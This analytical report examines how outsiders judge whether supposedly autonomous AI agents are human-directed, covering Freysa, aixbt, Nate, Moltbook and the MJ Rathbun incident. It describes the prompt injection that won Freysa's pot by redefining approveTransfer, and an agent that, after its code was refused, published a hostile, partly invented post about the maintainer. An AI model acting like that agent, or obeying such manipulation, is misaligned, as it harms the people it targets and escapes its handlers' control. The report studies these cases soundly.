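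Most of the familiar methods fail. An agent may be able to read codes sent by text message or email. A security key has no screen, so tapping it doesn't show which action the user was agreeing to. Ledger's cryptocurrency wallets have a screen and buttons that software can't operate, but the owner can share a signing key that comes from the written recovery phrase. Only three existing devices could meet the strong standard: two types of Ledger wallet, if they use a key that doesn't come from that phrase, and a device that banks issue to customers.

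Breckenridge and colleagues also built a phone app, Countersign, that meets it under some assumptions. The app displays the action, the person approves it with a fingerprint or face scan, and a key locked in the phone's secure hardware signs it. The service has to trust Google or Apple to vouch for the phone. On an iPhone, the service must also assume that nobody has removed Apple's software restrictions, because Apple provides no way to check.

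An approval of this kind would be strong evidence against a handler who claimed that the agent had got out of control, though it would not show that the handler had read what they approved. A post without an approval may still have come from a person, unless the social network refuses every post that lacks one, in which case nobody could run an unattended bot there. The service decides which actions need approval, so the check provides no evidence against a handler when the service doesn't ask for it.

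No service is known to require approvals this strong. Countersign is a prototype, and the Ledger wallets would need a specially written app. Android once had a feature that came close, in which secure hardware displayed the message and signed exactly what it had shown. Google dropped it because few developers used it and it cost too much to maintain.

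## November 2024 to 2025: Freysa, aixbt and Nate

Hardly anyone publishes certificates or signed approvals, so outsiders usually find out in other ways who is directing a product that supposedly runs itself. Freysa, a game in which an AI agent guarded a pot of money, came with published rules and instructions. People learned about the control panel behind aixbt, an AI account that comments on cryptocurrency, when somebody broke into the panel. Nate, a shopping app, allegedly relied on hundreds of hidden workers, and American prosecutors and regulators gave the fullest account of them in April 2025.

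### Freysa's published rules

Freysa went online on November 22, 2024, about three weeks after TEE_HEE. Its makers billed it as the world's first "adversarial agent game". A language model controlled a pot of cryptocurrency, with standing instructions not to pay it out. Anyone could pay to send the model a message, and whoever persuaded it to pay out would win the pot.

The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message cost $10, that each message raised the price of the next by 0.78 percent, up to a cap of $4,500, and that 70 percent of every fee went into the pot. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the project's public code, adds that the pot started at $3,000 and that a timer would start after 1,500 attempts without a winner.

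The model could call a tool named approveTransfer, which sent the pot to the player and ended the game. Players posed as security auditors or appealed to trust between humans and machines, and the model rejected 481 messages. The 482nd, from a player called p0pular.eth, succeeded by describing approveTransfer as the tool for accepting money and then offering to donate $100. The model called the tool to accept the donation, which sent the player $47,316.05. In all, 195 people played.

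### What Freysa's players could check

In *0xfreysa/agent*, the developer Simon Willison was skeptical of contests like this when the model's instructions are secret, but noted that anyone could inspect Freysa's. An operator who keeps the instructions secret can tighten them unnoticed whenever a player gets close. Freysa's players could read the instruction that the model would fail if it sent the money, "regardless of anything that is said", and plan around it.

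They could also check the arithmetic. By the published formula, the fees for 482 messages come to

$$\frac{10 \times (1.0078^{482} - 1)}{0.0078} \approx 53{,}000$$

dollars. Seventy percent of that is about $37,000, or $40,000 with the starting money, which is $7,000 less than the reported prize. Players paid in ETH, whose dollar price moves. The formula puts the last message at about $420, while Willison gives $444.36 and The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives $449.22, so ETH may have risen by 6 or 7 percent during the game. That would explain less than half of the difference. Perhaps somebody added money to the pot. The payments went through a public blockchain, so a player who cared could trace the rest without asking the makers.

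The weak point is that players had no certificate like TEE_HEE's to show that the published code was the code running. A handler could have given the model sterner instructions than the public ones, or stopped a payout before it happened. (Later versions kept the agent's keys in sealed hardware, according to onchainlu, in *Freysa*.)

The loss of the money was better evidence of the handlers' honesty than the code was, because a handler who was secretly blocking payouts would have had $47,000 to gain by blocking this one. The way Freysa lost also suggests that a model was making the decision, since a person guarding the pot is unlikely to have released it because a stranger had redefined a button. The winner could have been an insider, but there is no evidence of that.

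Willison found a log in the website's code that seemed to be the winning conversation. Anyone with access to the same model could replay it many times with the public instructions and count how often the model released the money. They could do the same with messages that Freysa had refused. If several of those messages won the money in nearly every replay, somebody was probably interfering with the refusals.

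People set Freysa's aim, wrote its rules and built the single tool that mattered, and the model decided only how to answer each message and whether to pay. In Feng and colleagues' terms, it had a lot of autonomy and very little agency. Freysa also had an X account, which announced that "Humanity has prevailed" when the game ended and later described Freysa as still learning to exist as "an economic entity". The rules of the game don't show who wrote or picked those posts.

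### The break-in at aixbt

aixbt started posting about cryptocurrency markets late in 2024, and traders followed it closely. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) called it "supposedly autonomous". On March 18, 2025, about 55 ETH left a wallet that the agent could spend from.

According to the handler, quoted in a Cryptonews report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, somebody got into the dashboard the handlers used to run the agent at 2:00 that morning (UTC) and queued two prompts telling it to transfer the money, which it did. The handlers then paused the dashboard and moved the agent's keys.

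The maintainer, who uses the name 0rxbt, said the loss of $100,000 was "not a result of agent manipulation" and that the AI and its X account were fine. Freysa's winner had tricked the model through the same channel as every other player. By 0rxbt's account, the aixbt intruder did not need to trick the agent, because it treated the intruder's prompts as its handlers' own. This explanation protected the agent's reputation but damaged its handlers', and it confirmed that the handlers could type orders to the agent.

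People with access to the dashboard could direct the agent and even make it spend money, apparently without anyone else's approval. The handlers could also move the keys afterward, which was further evidence that they were in charge.

The handlers may have kept the dashboard for emergencies and let the model write every post unprompted, or they may have queued a list of topics each morning. The dashboard's records would probably show how often they used it, but the handlers have the records.

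The evidence for the break-in is also thin. The Block wrote that the loss appeared to be "either a scam or an exploit". As with Truth Terminal's wallet, the blockchain doesn't record who decided to make the transfer. A dishonest handler could have sent the money to their own wallet and blamed a hacker. Either way, a person moved the agent's money, whether an intruder who commanded the agent through its dashboard or the handlers themselves.

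### Nate's hidden workers

Nate is an older case and, unlike the others, not a public personality. It is included because its founder, Albert Saniger, gave a figure for how autonomous it was.

Saniger founded the company in 2018, and the app opened to the public in July 2020. A shopper who found sneakers on a store's website could tap "buy" once, and the app would supposedly choose the size, enter the address and card details, and confirm the order. Nate charged $1 for this. In the dojo.live interview *The Future of E-commerce*, Saniger promised that users would "never have to manually check out on websites ever again", which would be true even if call center workers were checking out for them.

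He allegedly told investors much more. The table compares those statements with the allegations in the *Complaint* (2025) filed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. financial markets regulator, and in a press release on the criminal charges from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*.

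| | What Saniger allegedly told investors | What the government alleges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders completed without a person | 93 to 97 percent, and above 99 percent for the shoppers and sites Nate was aiming at (February 2020) | Virtually none in February 2020; "essentially zero" in June 2021 |
| Time per order | 10 seconds on average | Substantially longer |
| Technology | Neural networks that used websites as a shopper would | No working AI; simple bots from the fall of 2021 |
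| Human help | "without human intervention" | Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines |

The phrase "essentially zero" comes from a message an employee sent Saniger on June 11, 2021. That month, Nate closed a $34 million investment round and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares. The bots were also embarrassing, because he had told investors that bots crash whenever a store changes its website.

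Investors tested the app, but the tests misled them. Before one fund put in $4 million, one of its employees bought something through the app and saw the purchase go through. The SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers standing by during demonstrations to complete orders by hand, and gave staff a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that their later orders would be handled promptly. He also allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate, calling the figures a trade secret, and told the engineers working on automation not to discuss their progress with colleagues, so most employees didn't know the rate either.

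Ordinary customers were in a better position to notice, because some orders went through hours after the customer had tapped the button, according to The Information. If 95 percent of orders really went through in about ten seconds, and the slow ones were scattered at random, someone who placed two orders would find both slow only once in 400 tries. An investor could have tested this cheaply by ordering at inconvenient hours from an account with an unfamiliar email address. Slow orders would have been strong evidence against the claimed rate, but fast ones would have been weaker evidence for it, since a worker waiting for an order can be quick too.

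In June 2022 The Information reported, relying mainly on people with direct knowledge of the company, that workers had entered the data by hand for "a significant portion" of the orders in 2021, a milder claim than the government's. Saniger allegedly kept saying that people were needed only for jobs such as payment risk and labeling data, and for a few "edge cases". A planned third round of investment fell through. Gehan, in *Coatue-Backed 'AI' Shopping Startup Nate Has Slashed Most Staff*, reported that the app had stopped processing payments. Nate closed in January 2023, and investors who had put in over $42 million lost nearly all of it.

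### The case against Saniger

Prosecutors announced one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud on April 9, 2025, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC sued the same day, asking for penalties, repayment and a ban on Saniger running a public company.

Saniger denies the charges, and no jury has weighed them. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported the plea in December 2025, along with a $250,000 bond that lets Saniger live in Spain. *The First Real Test* (2026), a June note to clients from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described both cases as still in their early stages. It gave September 2026 as the deadline for pretrial motions in the criminal case and November 5 as the date of the next conference.

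Saniger's plea of not guilty doesn't explain the 93 to 97 percent, but his defense may have several ways to do so. His written answer to the investor covered "the automation piece only", set aside problems such as declined cards, and assumed a user base that represented the whole world. His lawyers could argue that he was estimating how well the software would do, not reporting how many orders it had handled. Prosecutors say that he had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, so there was a real project that failed. But the argument that he was estimating is harder to make because he was answering a question about how often "a human needs to get involved" at that time. His lawyers would also have to address the complaint's claim that his engineering leads had told him more than once that the AI didn't work yet.

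### Comparing the three ways of finding out

Freysa's makers published information about the game, so players could read it before spending any money. The makers chose what to publish, so the information covered only questions they had thought of or were willing to answer, and it described how the game was supposed to work. The payout made that description much more believable, but a handler whose agent never loses has no payout to offer as evidence.

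The aixbt break-in provided evidence of human control that is hard to dismiss as publicity, because nobody chose what it would reveal. The break-in came about four months after the agent's launch, and the evidence covers only one night. It shows that someone at the dashboard could command the agent, but very little about who had been commanding it before. The public learned even this much from a statement by the handlers, who could have said less.

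Only legal action uncovered what people inside a company had written to each other at the time. Similar evidence is missing for Truth Terminal. Ayrey's rejected drafts, if he kept them, would show how far he steered the bot, and a court could order him to produce them.

But a court needs a reason to get involved. Saniger's alleged victims had bought shares, which made a false statement about automation a possible securities fraud. A prosecutor would be much less likely to take up the case of someone who merely enjoyed a bot's posts, believing that no person had picked them. The process is also slow. The June 2021 message became public almost four years after it was sent and more than two years after Nate closed, and the first public doubts arose only after insiders talked to a reporter.

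Legal cases also often end before anyone tests the facts. In March 2024 the SEC accused two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, of advertising AI that they didn't have. They settled for $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the charges. The law firm Quinn Emanuel considers Saniger's the first case over claims about AI to head for trial rather than settle. If it gets there, the jury will have to decide whether he knowingly misled investors. It could do that without working out how many orders the software completed in any given month, and an acquittal wouldn't mean that the app had worked.

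## January and February 2026: Moltbook and the test of posting times

Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days people were sharing posts from it in which agents wondered whether they were conscious, founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. In the earlier cases, outsiders depended on a handler's statement, a break-in or a court filing to learn who was directing an agent. On Moltbook they could see the exact time of every post by thousands of agents. Ning Li, in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), used those times to estimate how many of the agents were running by themselves.

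### How agents came to post there

Matt Schlicht, whom Neowin identified as the chief executive of Octane AI, founded the site and said that an AI had written all its code. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, whose heartbeat timer activated them. Moltbook gave them a file of instructions, part of which Willison published on January 30. The instructions were for each agent to add a recurring task to its list. If at least four hours had passed since the last check, the agent was to fetch a second file from Moltbook's server and follow it.

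Glama's *Moltbook*, a third-party guide, describes the check as a "gentle reminder". The agent read its messages and the feed, considered posting if its last post was more than 24 hours old, and then browsed, voted and commented. So an agent could run on schedule without posting.

Willison was uneasy about agents that fetch instructions from a website and obey them, since whoever controlled the site could change what they all did. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that its makers had changed them six times by early March. After Moltbook capped what new agents could do on February 8, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. After a redesign around March 1 told agents not to post merely because it had been a while, daily posts fell by 48 percent. Other things were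 changing on the site too, but Moltbook's makers clearly helped direct every agent on it, in addition to whatever each handler had written.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 people

The site called itself "the front page of the agent internet". 404 Media reported that some AI users had convinced themselves the site was an uncontrolled experiment in agents talking to each other. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

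On January 31 the security company Wiz found that anyone could get into Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's code, which every visitor's browser downloads, contained a key to the database. Such a key is safe to publish if the database limits which records strangers can see, but Moltbook had set no such limits. Wiz could read every agent's secret token, which anyone could use to post as that agent. Wiz could also rewrite existing posts, and tested this by replacing a live one with a message about the test. Gizmodo credited a hacker, Jameson O'Reilly, with discovering the exposed tokens the same weekend.

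Moltbook fixed the last of the security holes at 01:00 UTC on February 1. Until then, nobody could be sure that a post came from the agent whose name was on it. Wiz showed that impersonation was possible but did not report that anyone had done it.

Moltbook also could not check whether an "agent" was an AI, so a person could register an account and post from it with an ordinary web request, without breaking in or using a model.

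The database also listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted in Fortune (2026), concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio is a good reason to distrust the 1.5 million figure, but it is weak evidence about who wrote the posts, because a person with 88 bots is less likely to be typing for each of them than a person with one.

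The ratio probably doesn't describe the agents that people were reading, either. Wiz noted that anyone could register millions of accounts with a simple loop, and most accounts seem never to have posted. Over 40 days, Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 accounts that had posted, 8 percent of 1.5 million. They also counted 106,916 owners' accounts on X, only eight of which had more than one agent. But 71 percent of the X accounts had a default picture and no description, so one person may have been behind many of them.

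### Li's method

Li reasoned that an agent left alone follows its heartbeat, so its posts should be evenly spaced. A person who prompts an agent does it when they feel like it, so the posts should come at uneven intervals. The measure of unevenness is the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes slow and fast posters comparable. An agent with gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours has a mean gap of 4 hours, a standard deviation of about 0.07 and a CoV of 0.02. Another agent, with gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, has nearly the same mean, 3.9 hours, but a standard deviation of 5.8 and a CoV of 1.48.

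Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days, then calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between posts for the 9,838 agents with at least five posts. Li excluded comments from this calculation because an agent may comment whenever somebody mentions it, which would make its timing look irregular even without human intervention.

| CoV | Li's label | Authors | Share |
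| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li called the first two groups, 15.3 percent of the authors, autonomous, and the last two, 54.8 percent, human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

### Where the famous posts came from

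For each of six things that had made Moltbook famous, Li then found the earliest post containing certain keywords and looked up its author's CoV. An earlier version of the analysis, covering ten days, gives details for four of the six.

| Story | First post (UTC) | Author's timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consciousness | January 28, 19:25 | Irregular |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | January 29, 00:42 | Very irregular |
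| Crustafarianism, a religion about crabs and molting | January 29, 20:40 | Very irregular |
| Hostility to humans | January 30, 01:01 | Mixed |

The other two were secret languages and the habit of writing about "my human". Their first authors had posted too rarely to classify. With the full data, Li traced four of the six stories to irregular accounts and one to a mixed account. The sixth, "my human", came from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. None came from a regular account, and Li concluded that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven.

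None of the six stories came from a regular account, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because only 15.3 percent of the accounts in Li's sample were regular. If timing had nothing to do with who started a story, six authors drawn at random from the sample would include no regular ones 37 percent of the time ($0.847^6$).

The keyword search may also have found the wrong authors. The keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and those for hostility to humans included "humans are", which would also match praise of humans. The search finds the first agent to use a phrase, but a different agent may have written the posts that people shared.

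Li also judged some of the posts by their style. The first consciousness post compared error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which Li considered consistent with careful human writing. Li also saw a person's humor in the Crustafarian announcement's claim that 63 "Prophet seats" remained. But language models readily produce comparisons across fields, and Ayrey's two unsupervised copies of Claude had already invented a mock religion in 2024.

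An agent called Dominus apparently wrote the consciousness post. Holly Lewis's *Autoreflection* (2026), a philosopher's study of Moltbook's first twelve days, covers comments, which Li's measure leaves out. On the night of that post, Dominus submitted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. No person types that fast, so software was sending the comments and a model very probably wrote them. Somebody may still have told Dominus what to talk about that evening.

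### Irregular posts without a person

Lewis accepts that a regular heartbeat is a sign of automation, but argues that "irregularity is not proof of human authorship". An agent may wake because somebody mentioned it, or hit a request limit and try again later. Its owner may close the laptop or run out of credit with the model provider.

It may also wake on time and decide not to post, and this alone is enough to defeat the test in most cases. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability $p$ each time, independently of what it did before. The number of wakings between posts then has mean $1/p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-p}/p$, so

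$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

For a CoV below 0.5, $p$ must be above 0.75. An agent that nobody touches but that posts at only half of its check-ins has a CoV of about 0.71, which puts it in the mixed group. Missing data has the same effect as skipped check-ins. Li's collection has fewer posts than the public dataset Lewis used, which has 290,251 from a slightly shorter period, so some agents may have posted more regularly than Li's data shows.

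Skipping can't push the long-run CoV above 1, so it doesn't explain the irregular group, but a change of schedule can push it that high. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook changed its instructions on February 5, in the middle of Li's fourteen days, from a check every four hours to one every 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check, for two days on the old schedule and one day on the new, would have 12 gaps of four hours and 48 gaps of half an hour, for a CoV of 1.17. Li's method would classify it as human-influenced, although it had followed its instructions exactly.

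Zerhoudi and colleagues applied a similar measure to the 100 most active agents that were still running in March. They used a lower threshold for "irregular", 0.7, and 99 of the 100 were well above it. The busiest agent had taken 58,995 actions, half of them within 0.012 seconds of the one before. These accounts were irregular because they worked in rapid bursts and then went quiet. The result shows that irregular timing in general can't be taken as a sign of a person, though it isn't a direct test of Li's method because it includes comments.

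### Regular posts with a person behind them

The test can also wrongly classify a human-run account as autonomous. Li acknowledged that a handler could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts at regular intervals. Ines could write a week of the gull's posts on Sunday and have a timer publish one every four hours, and the gull would be "very regular". Even without a timer, if she typed a post by hand every morning, at gaps of 23.5, 24.5, 24 and 24 hours, the CoV would be about 0.01, lower than that of the agent in the example above that supports Li.

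Li's best evidence of human control came from accounts with machine-like timing. Four accounts, the largest named EnronEnjoyer, wrote 32 percent of all comments in the first ten days, nearly all on February 5. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li inferred that one person was running all four with a script. That is probably right, although four separate bots watching the same list of new posts might also comment close together. Either way, a person could have set up the accounts for a purpose even though their timing was steady and automatic.

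Posting times are evidence about who started each run. They don't show who set the aim, who wrote the standing instructions, or whether anyone discarded drafts. Li also used two other signals. One was a content score from a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which rated each post for traits that Li treated as marks of human influence, such as advertising and overacted AI identity. The other was the owner's X account, which looked suspicious if it had no followers.

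Agents that posted irregularly were hardly more likely than others to have suspicious owners or suspicious content, which suggests that the three signals do not all measure the same thing. Li measured the agreement with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and it was 0.04 for both content and ownership. This is unsurprising, since somebody can tell a bot to advertise a coin and then leave it running on its timer for a week. The bot's content would correctly indicate human influence, while its timing would correctly indicate that it was running on its own.

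Li's ten-day analysis presented the three signals as converging. In the fuller version, Li conceded that they measure different things and said that the main support for the method came from a shutdown of the site.

### The 44-hour shutdown

According to Li, the security breach forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. Moltbook also reset every agent's token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected agents that depended on people to behave differently from the others, and reported that human-influenced agents came back first. Of the early returners, 87.7 percent posted at irregular times, compared with 36.9 percent of all the authors Li could classify at that stage.

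The more obvious problem is the 36.9 percent baseline, which comes from the ten-day data, where three posts were enough to classify an author. In the fourteen-day data, with a minimum of five posts, 54.8 percent of authors are irregular. If the figure for early returners stayed the same, the difference would shrink from 51 percentage points to 33.

More seriously, the shutdown itself may have made the returning agents look irregular. An agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has a gap of at least 44 hours in its record, and Li's description of the calculation mentions discarding only gaps shorter than a second. If the long gap stayed in, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for the whole fourteen days except during the shutdown would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44. Its CoV would be 1.02, just inside the "human-influenced" group. With a shorter record, it would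 usually score higher, up to about 1.5.

So even if every returning agent had been posting on a regular schedule, the method could have classified nearly all of them as human-influenced. Li reported an extremely small p-value for the comparison, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out bias in the measure. The check would be much better if the scores were based only on posts made before the shutdown.

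The same gap may have inflated the 54.8 percent figure, since it would affect every author who was active before and after it. Li found that the share of regular authors varied with the days included, from 9.2 percent in one period before the shutdown to 47.9 percent in one after the restart. Li attributed the variation partly to newly registered agents, which had fresh heartbeats, and partly to the greater irregularity that appears in longer records.

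The timing of the shutdown is also uncertain. Li dates it from about 17:35 UTC on January 31 to about 13:25 UTC on February 3, but those times are almost 68 hours apart. Starting it a day later would give 44 hours. Even then, the shutdown would include all of February 2, and Lewis quotes a post from that day. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found a spike of activity that day, and Li's own counts include 101 comments from the four prolific accounts. The site may have been down only for some users, or part of the gap may be in Li's data. Either kind of gap would raise the scores, but missing data would not show which agents needed a person.

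Even a clean shutdown would have been a weak test of whether agents acted on their own, because every agent needed its owner to enter a new token. The first agents to return had the most attentive owners, but an attentive owner may still let an agent write and post everything by itself.

Li also compared what agents wrote about before and after the restart. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43 to 0.14 percent of all posts, which Li took as a sign that people had been supplying the hostility. Posts with the phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2 to 7.0 percent, but Li attributed that drop to an interruption to Moltbook's automatic suggestions. Either drop could also have happened because a fashion passed or because different agents were posting.

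Li disclosed that the work took under three weeks from data collection to manuscript and relied heavily on AI coding tools, and warned that errors might remain.

### What "54.8 percent human-influenced" means

For 5,387 of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts was larger than the mean gap. That is under 10 percent of the 55,932 agents in the data, and the method doesn't cover agents that posted less often. The figure counts accounts, so it isn't the share of posts that people wrote. It also doesn't show that a person typed anything, because someone who triggers an agent by hand and lets it choose what to write produces the same irregular gaps as someone who dictates every word.

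At the other end of the scale, 15.3 percent of agents passed the test for autonomy. An agent can easily fail that test without any human intervention, so the result doesn't show that only 15.3 percent were autonomous.

Turning 54.8 percent into an estimate of how many agents had a person prompting them would require two error rates: how often untouched agents post irregularly, and how often hand-prompted ones do. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of hand-prompted agents are irregular. The share of hand-prompted agents that would produce Li's result then depends on the other rate:

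| Untouched agents that post irregularly | Hand-prompted agents, if 54.8% of all are irregular |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 56% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 12% |

Li did not know how any of the agents were handled, so could not find out which row is closest. Li named this as a limitation and suggested experiments in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. One could start with a few dozen OpenClaw agents, half left alone and half prompted by volunteers, on a schedule that changes partway through. It would measure the error rates for ordinary handlers, but not for one who is trying to deceive. Whether outsiders can ever tell prompted agents from unprompted ones became a formal dispute later in 2026.

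## February 2026: the MJ Rathbun agent and a reconstruction from public evidence

Li studied thousands of agents using only their posting times. In the same month, Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, gathered all the public evidence he could find about one agent, which had published an attack on him after he refused its code. He described the case in four blog posts, starting with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), and eventually put the chance that nobody had ordered the attack at 75 percent.

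### The refusal, the attack and the apology

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers review changes that other people propose. On February 10, 2026, according to NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. The agent's tests suggested a speed gain of about 36 percent.

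Shambaugh closed the proposal. Matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to be involved in every change, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than doing it himself would have taken, because the point was to teach somebody. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have merged the code anyway.

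According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), the agent published a post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" roughly 30 to 40 minutes after the refusal. The post, about 1,100 words long, listed Shambaugh's own speed improvements to the library, called him a hypocrite, and blamed the refusal on insecurity and a wish to "protect his little fiefdom". It used personal details from elsewhere on the web and presented some invented ones as fact. The agent then left a link to the post under the refused change with the words "Judge the code, not the coder", which Willison (2026) quoted in *12th February 2026*.

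Later on February 11, the agent published an apology titled *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. Longterm Wiki's copy begins, "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer." The agent promised to read projects' policies before contributing and to keep its replies about the work.

Shambaugh published his first post the next day, and it drew a large audience. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post instead of his. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story, but retracted its article because an AI tool used by its reporter had made up quotations attributed to Shambaugh.

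### What the handler disclosed

Nobody claimed the agent for six days. Then an anonymous person published a statement on the agent's blog. Shambaugh had asked anyone who came forward to prove ownership by posting a secret key on one of the agent's accounts, and publishing on the blog was about equally good proof. It showed that the person had access to the account, but not what they had been doing on February 11.

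The handler called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They set the agent up on an isolated virtual machine, told it to find and fix bugs, and had it schedule its own reminders to check GitHub for replies. They also told it to blog often about its work and its dealings on GitHub, so they could read the blog instead of getting messages. They switched between models from several companies so that no company would see everything the agent did, which also means that no company has a complete log.

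The handler said they supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its changes, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The handler denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. They said that after the agent reported the bad reaction, they wrote only "you should act more professional".

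One part of the denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, this is an admission, but a "not" is almost certainly missing, since the statements on either side are denials.

The handler also published the agent's SOUL.md, its file of standing instructions. It opens, "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Under the rule "Don't stand down", the agent should push back if it is right and not let humans or AI intimidate it. Other rules are to have strong opinions, call things out, swear when it fits, and support free speech. Under "The Only Real Rule", the agent must not be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else is "fair game".

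Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave often have to trick it past its safety training with elaborate prompts, and he found nothing of that kind. The published file also lacks the starter version's rule about checking before unrequested public actions, which is more telling.

### Three explanations

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the handler instructing, reviewing or approving it. He put the chance that the handler told the agent to write it, or expected it and approved, at 20 percent. He left a 5 percent chance that there was no agent, only a person who wrote the post or got it from a chatbot.

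He listed evidence for each explanation, but evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. The table sorts his main items by that test. The ratings are this report's rough judgments, not his.

| Evidence | If the agent acted alone | If the handler directed it | If a person posed as an AI | Who vouches for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 59 hours of activity, day and night | Expected | Expected | Very hard without a script | GitHub's public record |
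| A researched 1,100-word attack within the hour | Expected | Expected | Hard without a chatbot | Public record |
| Prose typical of a model, unlike the handler's | Expected | Expected | Expected, if a chatbot wrote it | The posts themselves |
| An apology and no further attacks | Fairly likely | Somewhat less likely | Somewhat less likely | The posts themselves |
| A comment that guidance came only afterward | Fairly likely | Less likely | Less likely | The agent |
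| The denial and the short messages | Expected | Expected, as a lie | Expected, as a lie | The handler only |
| The published SOUL.md | Expected | Expected, perhaps altered | Possible, as an invention | The handler, and an agent the handler controlled |
| Six days of silence, then anonymity | Likely | Likely | Likely | Public record |
| A coin launched on the story | Likely | Likely | Likely | Public record |

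The 59 hours come from a record of the agent's GitHub activity, which Shambaugh compiled after a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how. The agent worked at regular intervals from Tuesday evening to Friday morning and published the attack eight hours in. Nobody sits at a keyboard that long, so a program was almost certainly running. But the attack took only an hour or two, and the record would look the same if a handler had sent the agent one message in the eighth hour. Shambaugh acknowledged to Jim Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that someone could have been steering the agent part of the time, though clearly not all of it.

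Typing 1,100 words at 40 words a minute takes 27 minutes, which would have left about ten for reading up on Shambaugh and composing an argument. The speed is therefore good evidence that a model wrote the words, as is the style, with its dashes, bold type and short leading questions. Neither is evidence of who asked for them, because a person with a chatbot could easily have produced the text in that time.

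Shambaugh also compared punctuation. The handler's statement has curly apostrophes and the agent's posts have plain ones, which suggested to him that the handler had written the statement in a word processor and pasted it in. However, Longterm Wiki's copy of the apology also has curly apostrophes. Website software often converts plain apostrophes to curly ones, which may explain this, but then the comparison works only on the underlying files, not the finished pages. At best, it distinguishes two writers, which the handler's spelling mistakes had already done.

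### Where the 75 percent comes from

The rule for updating on evidence makes it easier to see what all this contributes. For any evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(\text{alone} \mid E)}{P(\text{directed} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{alone})}{P(\text{directed})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{alone})}{P(E \mid \text{directed})}$$

If the three explanations start out equally likely, and the GitHub record and the style are together ten times likelier with a real agent than without one, the chance that a person was posing as an AI drops to about 5 percent, which happens to be Shambaugh's figure. The other two rise to about 48 percent each and remain equal because the last fraction in the formula is 1.

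Shambaugh thought an agent acting alone was 3.75 times as likely as a directed one. That ratio has to rest on something other than the forensic evidence, and the handler's denial adds little support, since a handler who had directed the agent would also deny it. Shambaugh acknowledged that the handler's whole statement, including SOUL.md, could be made up. The agent also published a copy of the file, which matches except that it lacks the last several lines. But the handler controlled the agent, so its copy doesn't independently confirm the handler's.

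The agent's comment about guidance is slightly better evidence because it appeared before the handler came forward. The agent wrote that the instruction not to waste effort arguing with maintainers came after the matplotlib incident. It also wrote, in effect, that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh thought the comment too confused to rely on.

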